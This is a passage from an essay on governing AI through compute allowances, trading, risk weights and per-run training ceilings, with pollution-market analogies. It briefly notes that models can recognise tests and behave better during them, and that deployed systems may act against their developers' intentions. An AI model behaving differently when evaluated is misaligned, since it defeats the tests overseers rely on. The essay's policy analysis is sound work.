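The share depends on which frontier model we use for comparison. Covenant-72B used at least 0.5% as much compute as any 2026 Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

More compute also did not guarantee a better model. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* called Consilience 40B the largest distributed run yet. Lidin and colleagues tested it and three other models on a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing would give about 25%. Consilience scored 24.2%, while the much smaller INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally and released in 2023. The models were trained on different data, so the scores do not isolate the effect of training over the internet.

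Orion-100B, a newer run, trained a model with more parameters than Covenant-72B. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls it the largest decentralised run ever announced. It used 48 Nvidia A100 chips in five American data centres and reached about 65% of the speed of centralised training. But even at their full rated speed, 48 A100s would need about a year to perform as many FLOP as Covenant-72B used, so Orion-100B probably used less compute.

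Orion-100B matters more for who can take part. In most earlier runs, every participant had to hold the whole model. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* points out that for Covenant-72B this meant renting eight B200 chips at about $50 an hour, which few people can afford. If a run instead splits each copy of the model among many chips, someone with a single chip can join, so the run could draw on much smaller holders of allowances.

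Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet grew about 20-fold a year between 2020 and the end of 2025, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, internet runs would catch up with frontier runs in about five and a half years, and a successor to Covenant-72B would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about one year. Growth may already be slowing, since Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience 40B.

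The harder problem is gathering enough chips. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, was fast enough at its peak to do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The machines that run Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, enough to buy an AI data centre that could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI uses these comparisons to suggest that networks training models over the internet could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, but does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade. A cap might give holders of a few spare allowances a new reason to combine them, although they could simply sell them instead.

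### Runs across a company's own data centres

Large companies have already trained frontier models on chips pooled from several sites. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 were both trained across multiple clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this practice from community training over the internet, and the difference matters for regulators. A company can fill its data centres with matching chips, connect the sites with fast cables and schedule all the work itself.

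One reason to spread a training run across sites is that it is easier to find one gigawatt of electricity in each of ten places than ten gigawatts in one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* notes that a very large project would spend much of its compute on producing synthetic data and on the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Both are easier to divide among sites than pretraining.

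When one company owns all the sites, its allowances already show how much compute it could pool. The five developers are the harder case. They have large data centres and could afford good links, so they would face fewer technical problems than thousands of volunteers. Their main obstacle would be commercial, because rivals would have to share their methods and agree on who controls the finished model. Governments might find that easier. The idea that mid-sized countries should build frontier models together relies on this kind of pooling.

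### Pooling over time

A developer can also combine allowances from different years. Single runs can only usefully last so long, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI finds that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. But a developer can save a finished model and train it further the following year, or bank its allowances and use them all at once.

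When methods improve quickly, banking allowances for one large run allows much more effective training than continuing to train the same model each year. Suppose a developer receives 20 units a year and algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year. If it trains the same model for three years, and better methods add nothing to what the model has already learned, the first year's work is worth only 0.6 of a unit by the third year and the second year's 3.3. The final model is as good as one from a fresh run of about 24 units. If the developer instead banks its allowances for two years, it can do a 60-unit run with the latest methods in the third. If efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year, continued training is worth about 31 units, still only about half as much as banking. A regulator worried about pooling over time should therefore look first at the rules on banking.

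Developers can also merge models. If several copies of a model train separately and synchronise only once, at the end, the simplest form of DiLoCo is the same as "souping", the researchers' term for averaging the parameters of finished models. A version of DiLoCo that synchronises after every step is equivalent to ordinary training. There is no mathematical threshold between these two cases at which one run becomes several.

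A model can also learn from another model's output, through distillation or synthetic data. INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run that Epoch AI had found by the end of 2025, combined this with continued training. Its developer, Prime Intellect, started from an existing model, QwQ-32B. More than 800 nodes took part, and most of them produced attempts at problems for the model to learn from. Producing these attempts took four times as much compute as adjusting the model's parameters. A rule that counted only the compute used to adjust parameters would miss four-fifths of the new compute, as well as all the compute used to train QwQ-32B.

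### What counts as one run

Any limit on run size therefore needs a definition of a run. Suppose a developer starts with an open-weight model that took 30 units of compute to train and trains it further, using 10 units at its own site and 10 at a partner's. It also uses 5 units to generate practice problems with another company's model, which took 60 units to train.

| What the rule counts | Size of the run |
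|---|---|
| New training at the largest site | 10 |
| New training at all sites | 20 |
| All new training, plus writing the practice problems | 25 |
| All of that, plus training the original model | 55 |
| All of that, plus training the model that wrote the problems | 115 |

The same model counts as 10 units or 115, depending on how the rule defines a training run. Both a per-run ceiling and a scheme that charged more for larger runs would need such a definition, and a narrow one would reward developers for dividing their work.

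Counting by site is the simplest method, but it is already out of date because companies train across several data centres. The American rule on remote access to chips avoids this problem by treating linked data centres as one. The European Union's AI Act counts more broadly and is close to the method in the third row.

The last two rows measure more fully what went into a model, but they create a problem for a market. Suppose ten developers each build on the same model, which took 30 units of compute to train. An aggregate cap must count those 30 units only once, when the original developer uses them, or developers would have to buy allowances for computing that nobody did. A limit on run size must count all 30 units toward each of the ten new models, because each benefits from all of them. The regulator would need two sets of accounts, one for the compute used each year and another for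 the compute in each model's history.

A history rule could heavily burden people who pose no threat. If a university team spent 0.01 units adapting a 30-unit open-weight model to medical records, the result would count as a 30.01-unit model. That would put the team over a 25-unit ceiling even though it had done no large-scale computing. The regulator could exempt additions that are small compared with the original model, but it would then have to add up repeated additions to prevent a series of them from becoming a large run.

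An even broader rule would also count the compute used to train a model's teachers, meaning the older models whose output it learns from. Much of the recent text on the web comes from AI, so almost any new model learns partly from older ones, and its developer cannot know which. The rule could exempt text written before a certain date and count only material that a developer deliberately generates or buys. Even then, a small company would often have to rely on figures from a larger one, which may regard its training compute as a trade secret.

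### Who has to add it up

A regulator also has to decide which compute to count towards each company's total. A limit on holdings would require it to include subsidiaries' compute and rented chips. Colossus 1 would then count towards Anthropic's total rather than SpaceX's, because Anthropic rents the chips and decides how to use them.

A regulator could not use common ownership to identify the participants in Covenant-72B, who were mostly strangers. But the run had an organiser, Covenant AI, and the system scored each contribution before including it in the model. The regulator could make the organiser of a run responsible for counting all its compute, whether or not the participants have any business connection. This rule would also cover the five developers.

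The burden on ordinary collaboration depends on how loosely the regulator defines a joint run. Two companies that share safety tests or publish their methods are not training one model, and a rule that counted them as one holder would discourage both practices. Two universities that train a model together are conducting a joint run, but their combined compute may be tiny. A sensible rule would apply only when participants contribute to the same model and their total compute is near the limit. Some research groups would still have to keep records that they don't keep now.

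The alternative is to restrict the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to prevent very large runs, including chips that work only in fixed groups and have limited connections to other chips. The paper acknowledges that not all of its hardware mechanisms are ready to use. Limiting connections would be more effective if training always needed constant communication. In Google's simulation, eight data centres needed less than half a percent of the usual bandwidth, which suggests that a limit strict enough to stop technical pooling might also interrupt everyday traffic between data centres.

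## Could riskier training runs be made to use up more allowances?

Once a regulator can tell which compute belongs to a single training run, it could require more allowances for runs it considers more dangerous, much as a trading ratio requires more for sulphur released upwind of a city. It would multiply the number of allowances a developer must surrender by a risk weight. With good weights, developers could still trade, but compute for the most dangerous runs would cost the most.

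### Christoph's proposal

In February 2026, Christoph, an economist and fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, outlined a scheme centred on a risk weight. The regulator first decides which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. It caps the total compute for those runs in a given period, and developers obtain allowances in units of compute. Independent evaluations then set a multiplier for each developer. With a multiplier of 1.5, a run of 20 units would need 30 allowances, and with 0.8 it would need 16. A developer can reduce the number of allowances it needs by investing in evaluations, security and safeguards, and can sell any left over.

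Christoph would enforce this with random audits and rising penalties, so that complying costs less than cheating without anyone having to watch every run. If audits catch one hidden unit in ten, the fine for each has to be more than ten times the price of an allowance. That works well for carbon, because a firm that emits a tonne too many can make up for it the next year. But a fine cannot undo a dangerous training run, because someone may already have copied the model.

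Auctioning the allowances would raise money, which Christoph would spend partly on audits and evaluation in countries that lack them. Groups of countries could also recognise one another's audits, so developers don't have to repeat them.

He acknowledges the danger that developers will split their workloads, and he also worries that monitoring could turn into government surveillance of private research. He sees the scheme as one layer among several, alongside incident reporting and rules for particular uses. The proposal is a short article that gives no formula for the multiplier, no size for the cap and no scale of penalties, and he does not seem to have published a longer version.

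Christoph replies that bank regulators already deal with similar doubts. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, and riskier loans require more. Under the first international rules, agreed in Basel in 1988, $100 lent to a company required $8 of capital, a $100 mortgage usually required $4, and lending to the governments of most rich countries required none. He concludes that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all".

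The comparison with banks is helpful, but it makes the AI case look stronger than it is. Bank risk weights can be badly wrong, as when European banks held Greek government bonds at a weight of zero until Greece defaulted in 2012, but supervisors can use long records of loan losses to correct them. Bank capital also absorbs the loss when a loan goes bad, whereas a surrendered allowance doesn't cover any of the damage from an accident.

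### Weighting the developer

Christoph's multiplier depends mainly on how a developer behaves, so unlike the spending threshold of Ball and Ramakrishnan, it has to rank developers.

The effect on trade can be large. In the five-developer example, the leader earns √6 times as much as the others from the same compute. Suppose each unit of compute uses up m allowances, where m is the developer's weight. By the square-root rule, each developer's compute ends up proportional to (k/m)², so doubling one developer's weight cuts its compute relative to the others' to a quarter of what it was. The table varies the leader's weight and keeps everyone else's at 1.

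| Leader's weight | Leader's compute | Each other developer | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 6.25 | 175 |
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 78.6 |

A weight of 2 almost removes the leader's advantage. A weight of 0.5, given for being twice as safe, lets the leader train on 150 units, more than the whole cap was supposed to allow. If danger rises with the square of a run's size, halving the danger of each run doesn't offset the increase in size. The leader's score is 0.5 × 150², or 11,250, compared with 3,600 for an ordinary 60-unit run.

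The regulator can ensure that total compute never exceeds the cap by never letting the weight fall below 1. Careful developers would then use the standard number of allowances per unit of compute, and careless ones would use more. Christoph's multiplier can raise or lower the requirement, which gives developers a stronger incentive to be safe but leaves total compute uncertain.

### Weighting the size of the run

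The regulator could instead weight the run itself and ignore who carries it out. Suppose a run of c units needs

c²/20

allowances. A run of 20 units needs 20, as it would without a weight. A run of 60 needs 180, more than the whole cap of 100. A developer that bought every allowance in the market could train a run of only √2,000, or 44.7 units.

This rule fixes the sum of the squares of all the run sizes at 2,000, its value before any trade. If danger grows with the square of size, a sale no longer changes the total danger, and the market works like a carbon market. The rule could also use a power other than the square. If a run of 20 always needs 20 allowances and the requirement rises with size to the power α, the largest possible run is 20 × 5^(1/α).

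| Power (α) | Allowances for a 60-unit run | Largest run with all 100 allowances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 104 | 58.5 |
| 2 | 180 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 540 | 34.2 |
| 10 | 1.18 million | 23.5 |

The weight also discourages the leader from enlarging its run long before there are no more allowances to buy. Under the square rule, adding a unit to a run of c units takes c/10 allowances, so the thirtieth unit takes about three. If each developer does one run, the leader ends up with 30 units and the others with 16.5 each. Saving allowances also helps less, since a developer that collected every allowance for three years could train a run of 77.5 units, compared with 300 in an unweighted market.

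However, a run of one unit needs only a twentieth of an allowance, so 100 allowances would cover 2,000 such runs, or 2,000 units of compute. A regulator that also wants to limit total compute could require either c or c²/20 allowances for a run of c units, whichever is larger. Trade then nearly stops, with the leader at about 22 units and the others at just under 19 each.

A developer can also save allowances by splitting a run. Three runs of 20 units need 60 allowances in total, while one run of 60 units needs 180. If the three models stay separate, the regulator has no reason to object, since none of them used more than 20 units. But the developer may later merge them or train one on another's answers, and saving 120 allowances is a strong incentive to disguise one run as three. The rule therefore has to count related runs together, though it is difficult to define which runs are related.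 It could require allowances for additions by the same formula, so that extending a 20-unit model by another 20 units would take 60 allowances, the difference between 80 and 20.

A training run's size is easy to measure, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute only a "very imperfect proxy for risk", less directly tied to risk than a model's capabilities are. The paper argues that a compute threshold should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, and a steep size weight comes close to doing that. If training became six times more efficient in a year, next year's 20-unit run would match a 120-unit run today but still need only 20 allowances.

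The regulator could keep tightening the rule, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Puri's finding that simply lowering compute thresholds to catch small but dangerous models would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends combining compute with other measures, which a market could do by multiplying the two weights. A developer with a weight of 2 would then need c²/10 allowances, so even with the whole cap it could train with no more than 31.6 units.

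### When more accurate weights made a market worse

Scientists can estimate the harm from a tonne of pollution far better than anyone can estimate the harm from a training run. Even so, weighting allowances by those estimates does not always improve a pollution market.

In *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources*, Fowlie and Muller (2013) studied the NOx Budget Program, a one-for-one market. Using detailed data from the programme, they estimated what would have happened if the price of emitting had varied with the damage each source did. Contrary to their expectations, this would have lowered welfare, meaning the value of the avoided damage minus the cost of the cuts, because cutting emissions turned out to cost more than regulators had expected. With perfect information, the weighted market would have raised welfare.

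The two plants from earlier show how this can happen. A tonne does $30 of harm at plant A and $150 at plant B. The cost of cutting one more tonne rises by 20 cents with each tonne cut at A and by 80 cents at B. The regulator sets a cap that requires 337.5 tonnes of cuts in total. In a one-for-one market, A cuts 270 tonnes and B cuts 67.5. With a ratio of 5 to 1, A cuts 150 and B cuts 187.5, which prevents much more harm but costs much more. Now suppose all the costs turn out three times as high as expected.

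| Policy | Net benefit, costs as expected | Net benefit, costs tripled |
|---|---|---|
| One-for-one market | $9,100 | −$9,100 |
| Market weighted by harm | $16,300 | −$16,300 |
| Single tax of $54 a tonne | $9,100 | $3,000 |
| Tax equal to harm ($30 and $150) | $16,300 | $5,400 |

Neither market requires smaller cuts when cutting becomes more expensive, and the weighted market commits the plants to the more expensive cuts. Under a tax, the plants cut less when costs rise, so the charge that tracks damage more accurately remains the better one. Fowlie and Muller likewise found that, for nitrogen oxides, a tax that varied with damage did better than a weighted market. In the journal version, Fowlie and Muller (2019) state their main result more cautiously, writing that one-for-one trading "can dominate" when costs exceed expectations.

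Regulators would have found it hard to foresee those costs plant by plant. Deschenes and Weber estimate that the programme led the average coal unit to cut 112 tons a month in summer, but individual units' responses ranged from a cut of 1,038 tons to an increase of 165.

Holland and Yates (2015), in *Optimal trading ratios for pollution permit markets*, asked what the best trading ratio would be. It equals the ratio of the damages if the regulator knows every firm's costs, but if only the firms know them, the best ratio is generally different, even for carbon dioxide.

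A regulator sets the cap in advance, so it will turn out too tight if cuts prove expensive and too loose if they prove cheap. Unequal ratios let total emissions adjust. Suppose A must surrender one allowance per tonne and B must surrender two. If A sells 20 allowances to B, A emits 20 tonnes less and B only 10 more, so the total falls by 10. If B sells 20 to A, the total rises by 10. A regulator who expects A to be the buyer in expensive years can therefore use the ratio to loosen the cap in those years and tighten it in cheap ones. But marginal abatement costs are then no longer equal, so the cuts cost more than they need to.

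How much this matters depends mostly on how uncertain the costs are. In simulations of a global carbon market, the gains over damage-based ratios ranged from substantial to trivial. Holland and Yates (2014), a working paper, found a similar range when it added a nitrogen market for rivers in North Carolina and Virginia.

When developers cut compute, they give up research and services whose value is at least as hard to predict as the price of a filter. A regulator therefore could not work out the best weight from a risk score alone, even a perfect one. Holland and Yates's reasoning also favours firms whose use rises with the allowance price. In an AI boom that might well be the leading developer, which is an uncomfortable result because its runs are also the largest.

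But the warning from nitrogen oxides may be weaker for AI. Fowlie and Muller assumed that each extra ton from a source does the same harm. If harm from AI jumps once a training run passes some size, a limit that proves too expensive may be a much smaller mistake than one that proves too loose. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1974 that fixed quantities are safer than fixed prices when harm rises steeply. His argument applies to some AI risks better than to most air pollution.

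### Scoring a risk that has never occurred

With no past disasters to study, a regulator could look at how long developers have gone without one. Five developers would all get through five years without a disaster 78% of the time if each had a 1% chance of one every year, and 36% of the time if each had a 4% chance. A clean record is therefore weak evidence for deciding whether a developer should surrender one allowance or four per unit of compute.

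Expert judgement can stand in for a record, but the judgements vary widely. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a developer should divide its compute, first using a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and then 25%. Gan says both figures are part of a scenario built on risk judgements and are not estimates.

The model also separates two sources of danger that a charge on training would treat as one. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, however slowly it happens. State risk builds up each month an AI system is in use, because people have repeated chances to misuse it and the system has repeated chances to act against its developer's intentions. A developer that pays only once, when it trains the system, has no further reason to limit state risk.

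Tests give evidence about a particular model, but detecting rare failures takes a great many of them. A model that fails once in 333 attempts has about a one in twenty chance of passing 1,000 independent tests in a row, yet it would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it, and then more tests of the same kind add little. And evaluators can only test for dangers they have thought of. For this reason, Al Ramiah and colleagues reject evaluations as the main threshold and fall back on compute, which has the weaknesses described above.

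The regulator would also struggle to score a training run in advance, because nobody can test a model before it exists. It could set a provisional weight based on the developer's earlier models and correct it after training. But if evaluators then raised the weight of a 60-unit run from 1 to 2, the developer would owe another 60 allowances for a model it had already trained. This would give developers some reason to make the evaluators' work difficult.

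Much of the evidence has to come from developers, because they know the most about their own models and safeguards. Laws in the European Union, the United States and China already require developers to report on their systems, according to the United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025), which warns that such reports do not replace outside checks. Developers would have more incentive to make their reports look favorable as the price of allowances rose. If a run's allowances cost $200 million at a weight of 1, lowering the weight to 0.8 saves $40 million, whether the developer does so by improving its safeguards or only its test results. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the same weakness in tax breaks for AI systems that score well on safety benchmarks, since a firm may pass the formal test without reducing the risk much.

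### When a rough weight is good enough

Only relative weights affect the market, so a regulator does not need to know the absolute chance of a catastrophe. As Holland and Yates note, multiplying all the weights and the cap by the same number changes nothing. If experts disagree about whether the danger is 25% or 75% but agree that one developer is riskier than another, they are disagreeing about the cap.

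The relative weights need not be exact, either. Suppose two developers earn equally from compute, but each unit of compute is four times as dangerous with the careless developer as with the careful one. The regulator adjusts the cap so that total compute stays at 100 units. The second-to-last column gives the total danger if it is proportional to the size of each developer's run, and the last column gives it if danger grows with the square of that size.

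| Weights, careful and careless | Compute, careful and careless | Danger, proportional | Danger, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50 and 50 | 250 | 12,500 |
| 1 and 2 | 80 and 20 | 160 | 8,000 |
| 1 and 4 | 94 and 6 | 118 | 9,000 |
| 2 and 1 (wrong way round) | 20 and 80 | 340 | 26,000 |

With proportional danger, a weight of 2 gets most of the benefit of the correct weight of 4, and is worth using if the regulator ranks the developers correctly more than half the time. This is the best case for Christoph's view that imperfect pricing is worthwhile, and it seems attainable where developers differ in something an inspector can check, such as security.

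If danger grows with the square of a run's size, the regulator has to judge developers correctly more than three times in four, because a mistake gives a careless developer a very large run. The accurate weight of 4 is also slightly worse than the rough weight of 2, because it concentrates nearly all the compute in one run, even though a careful developer conducts it. A developer weight should therefore be combined with a size weight when the main worry is the largest run.

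Errors in the scores do not average out, because a developer whose weight is mistakenly low pays less for compute and so buys more of it. If the developers that are best at passing tests are no safer than the others, they would still get more compute. Equal weights would then be better, and would cost less to administer.

A weight also assumes that developers respond sensibly to a price. Gan cites work by Guerreiro and colleagues showing that taxes fall short when developers hold different beliefs about risk. A developer that wrongly thinks its run is safe ignores the danger to itself, and may pay a price that would stop a better-informed rival.

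*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* raises a more basic objection, that some losses are so large compared with any possible payment that a charge trivialises them. A catastrophe would be such a loss. A weight can make a dangerous run expensive, but it prevents the run only if the developer cannot get enough allowances. With a cap of 100, to be sure of keeping a reckless developer below 20 units by a developer weight alone, the regulator would have to know beforehand that the developer was reckless and give it a weight of more than 5.

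## Would a fixed ceiling on each training run make trading safe?

A risk weight stops a reckless developer only if the regulator already knows which developer is reckless. A per-run ceiling does not require that knowledge because it limits the size of every training run, and developers cannot raise it by buying allowances.

### Two limits at once

A regulator could combine such a ceiling with a market. Developers would trade allowances freely under an aggregate cap, here 100 units a year, while a separate law would forbid any training run above, say, 25 units. A 25-unit run would require 25 allowances, and a developer that owned 60 still couldn't do a larger run.

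American law treats sulphur dioxide in much the same way. The Acid Rain Program let power stations trade allowances nationwide, and from 2000 the government could issue only about 8.9 million tons' worth a year. Federal standards also limit the concentration of sulphur dioxide in every area's air, and states must have policies for meeting them. If an area fails, regulators can refuse permits for new facilities there, and the EPA can take over the state's air policy, as Nives Dolšak explains in a chapter of *Property in Land and Other Resources*, edited by Cole and Ostrom (2012).

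Under the statute that set up the market, *Sulfur dioxide allowance program for existing and new units*, allowances do not affect a power plant's duty to comply with those air standards and state plans. Suppose a state plan limits a plant to 60 tons a year because the air in the town beside it is close to the legal limit for sulfur dioxide. If the plant buys 100 allowances, it can still emit only 60 tons and has to sell or bank the other 40 allowances.

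Once a generating unit received allowances, they replaced any other emission limits in the same part of the law. A law on compute would have to be equally clear about which limits still apply after a purchase.

The precedent suggests that the design is workable, but not that it removes all the harm from trade. Chan and colleagues estimate that trading raised health damage by 1.8%, even though the local standards applied throughout. Those standards limit the worst concentrations, but extra pollution also hurts people where the air is within the limit. Several states also still exceeded the sulphur dioxide standard in 2011, according to Dolšak.

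A ceiling on training runs should be easier to enforce in one respect than a limit on the sulphur dioxide over a town, because a training run usually has one organiser, whom the regulator can hold responsible for all of it. Many chimneys may contribute to the sulphur dioxide, so the state has to decide how much each may emit.

### What the leader can still do

In the five-developer example, the leader bought 40 units and ended up with 60, while the others kept 10 each. With a ceiling of 25 units per run, the leader can no longer put all 60 into one run, but it can do two runs of 25 and one of 10. The table adds this case to the earlier comparison.

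| Risk function | Before the sale | After, no ceiling | After, ceiling of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Largest run | 20 | 60 | 25 |
| Sum of squares | 2,000 | 4,000 | 1,750 |
| Sum of square roots | 22.4 | 20.4 | 25.8 |

If danger is proportional to the size of the largest run, the sale raises it by a quarter under the ceiling instead of tripling it. If danger grows with the square of size, the total is lower than before the sale, because the same 100 units now go into seven runs instead of five. If danger grows more slowly than size, as it may for accidents, going from five runs to seven raises the total by 15%. So the ceiling works well against the danger that makes trade in compute most worrying, but the risk from ordinary accidents rises slightly.

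The leader could instead do one run of 25 units and use the other 35 for experiments, which a per-run ceiling wouldn't prevent. If it used all 60 for research, Greenblatt's formula implies that its progress would be 64% faster than before the sale, with or without the ceiling. It could also use the 35 units for inference and run far more copies of its best model than anyone else. The ceiling would also do little if the leader could merge its three models into a better one. Whether it could do so depends on how the law defines a run.

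### What a ceiling does to the price

A ceiling also affects who buys allowances and how much they cost. In the earlier market, each developer bought compute until one more unit was worth no more than its price. A developer at the ceiling has to stop sooner, so the condition becomes

k/(2√x) = p + λ

where λ is the amount by which another unit in its run would be worth more than the market price p. For a developer below the ceiling, λ is zero.

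Suppose first that the leader uses compute only for one training run a year. With a ceiling of 25, it buys 5 units instead of 40, and the other developers keep 75. Each of them has more compute than it would without the ceiling, so an extra unit is worth less to them, and the price falls from 0.158 to 0.115.

If the leader also serves customers, and earns as much per unit of compute from them as a small developer earns from its run, it has a reason to buy more than 25 units. The market then loses less from the ceiling.

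| Leader's uses of compute | Ceiling | Leader holds | Price | Rise in total earnings from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | None | 60 | 0.158 | 9.6% |
| One run | 25 | 25 | 0.115 | 2.5% |
| One run and customers | None | 63.6 | 0.166 | 11.6% |
| One run and customers | 25 | 40 | 0.129 | 6.4% |

Adding the ceiling as a second layer removes about three-quarters of the gain from trade in the first case and a little under half in the second. The loss is smaller when developers have more uses for compute besides their largest run.

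The lower price helps everyone below the ceiling, including companies that only run finished models. But it weakens the incentive to use compute efficiently, and brings in less money if the government auctions the allowances. A low enough ceiling can also make the aggregate cap irrelevant. If three developers each did one run of 25 units and nothing else, they would need only 75 of the 100 allowances, and the price would fall to zero.

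A low allowance price can also mislead the regulator. In the first case, another unit in the leader's run would be worth 0.245 to it, more than twice the market price. The leader could gain the difference by breaking the ceiling, for instance by disguising one run as two. A regulator who judged the temptation to cheat by the allowance price would wrongly think it had eased, because the leader would now be tempted to break the ceiling instead of the cap.

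### The ceilings that people have proposed

The treaty that Andrea Miotti helped draft would start by banning AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show that they had suitable safeguards, such as good security, risk assessments and outside audits. The draft uses compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. An international agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely.

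The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) proposed agreement to prevent premature superintelligence has the same maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also limit any unmonitored facility to the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their usual rated speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, or two if they used less precise arithmetic. The limit on facilities would therefore make it hard to break the FLOP limit in secret.

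These are very strict ceilings. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 1/500 the size of Grok 4's, which is the largest known. Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet, used about half the compute that a 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling would allow.

Anthony Aguirre proposes a much higher ceiling in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. The total compute used to produce any output of an AI model could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and no AI system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP a second. Aguirre calls total compute a very imperfect proxy for capability and risk, but chooses it because regulators can measure and verify it. He expects the limits to prevent only a runaway to superintelligence, and would rely on legal liability and safety regulation for weaker but still dangerous systems. Chips could help enforce the limits, for example by connecting only to approved chips or requiring a new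 licence after a certain amount of computing.

His training limit is about twice the compute used to train Grok 4. It would not have affected most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, many of which took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The speed limit is also generous. On Bornstein and Bedi's figures, 10²⁰ FLOP a second would let two million copies of a half-trillion-parameter model work together, each producing 50 tokens a second.

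AI 2040's *Plan A* would raise its common ceiling over time instead of keeping it fixed. Companies in several countries would scale up slowly together and reach superintelligence only in 2040.

None of these proposals needs trading. Each would stop developers from training above the ceiling, so a government that worries only about the most capable model has no use for allowances. Allowances become useful if the government also wants to limit things the ceiling doesn't restrict, such as the number of models, the compute used for experiments and the number of copies running. Trading would then let developers and their customers decide who gets the limited total. With a ceiling as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, most trades would be for inference compute, because nobody could train a frontier model.

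### How quickly a ceiling goes out of date

A ceiling in FLOP limits the computation used to train a model, not the model's capabilities. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a training run of 25 units next year will match one of 150 units today. To hold capability constant, the regulator would have to lower the ceiling from 25 units to about 4.2 over that year. The table also shows the slower estimate of 2.5-fold a year.

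| Years from now | What 25 units can do, at sixfold | Ceiling needed, at sixfold | What 25 units can do, at 2.5-fold | Ceiling needed, at 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 150 | 4.2 | 63 | 10 |
| 2 | 900 | 0.69 | 156 | 4 |
| 3 | 5,400 | 0.12 | 391 | 1.6 |

At the faster rate, a run at the strictest proposed ceiling, 10²⁴ FLOP, could in less than four years match what a run at the loosest, 10²⁷ FLOP, achieves today. At the slower rate, this would take about seven and a half years. Aguirre accepts that better algorithms may make lower limits necessary, or may make the amount of compute largely irrelevant.

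Cheaper hardware lets many more people afford a training run just below the ceiling, which makes the aggregate cap more important. It does not weaken the ceiling itself, because a model still needs the same number of FLOP. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that cheaper hardware and more efficient algorithms together would cut the cost of training a model to any given capability about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year (CNAS, 2024).

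Efficiency may improve more slowly for runs below a ceiling, since some methods help large runs much more than small ones. But a ceiling also gives developers a strong reason to look for methods that work at the permitted size. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes a similar shift if developers run short of the resources to scale up pretraining. They would turn to other ways of improving models, leaving gaps in rules based on the size of pretraining. The paper therefore also considers monitoring inference compute, data and new algorithms.

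### Rules for lowering it

If the law lowers the ceiling on a fixed schedule, developers can plan ahead, but somebody has to guess the rate of progress. Suppose the schedule assumes a 2.5-fold yearly gain and the true figure is sixfold. After two years the ceiling is 4 units, and a 4-unit run can do what 144 units do today. If the schedule instead assumes a sixfold gain and the true figure is 2.5-fold, the ceiling falls to 0.69 units, and a run of that size can do only what 4.3 units do today. Past averages may also be a poor guide, because Cotra and Denain found a sharp acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026.

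The regulator could measure progress instead. Lifland and colleagues suggest that the US government track frontier models with a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally adding private tests that developers cannot prepare for. They would use the results to adjust the minimum shares of compute that companies must devote to customers and safety research, but the same method could set a ceiling. If this year's best 25-unit model scores as well as a 60-unit model did last year, efficiency has risen 2.4-fold, and the 25-unit ceiling should fall to 10.4 units. However, the regulator would learn this only after somebody had trained the better model.

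Lowering the ceiling also shifts the market from large training runs towards research. At 4.2 units, five runs of the largest permitted size would use only 21 of the 100 allowances. Developers could spend much of the rest on experiments that help them find more efficient algorithms, which would force the regulator to lower the ceiling again. An aggregate cap that leaves plenty of compute for research therefore makes the ceiling less effective.

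Each reduction would cost some allowance holders money, because the price of allowances falls when the largest buyers need fewer. The sulphur statute addresses a similar problem by defining an allowance as a limited authorisation, not a property right, and letting the government restrict or cancel it. A compute law would need the same clause to keep developers from demanding compensation every time better algorithms forced a change.

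### Limiting what a model can predict

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested limiting a result of training instead. He proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One milestone he gives as an example is a successor to the current monitoring method, in which people or other AI systems read the reasoning a model writes down.

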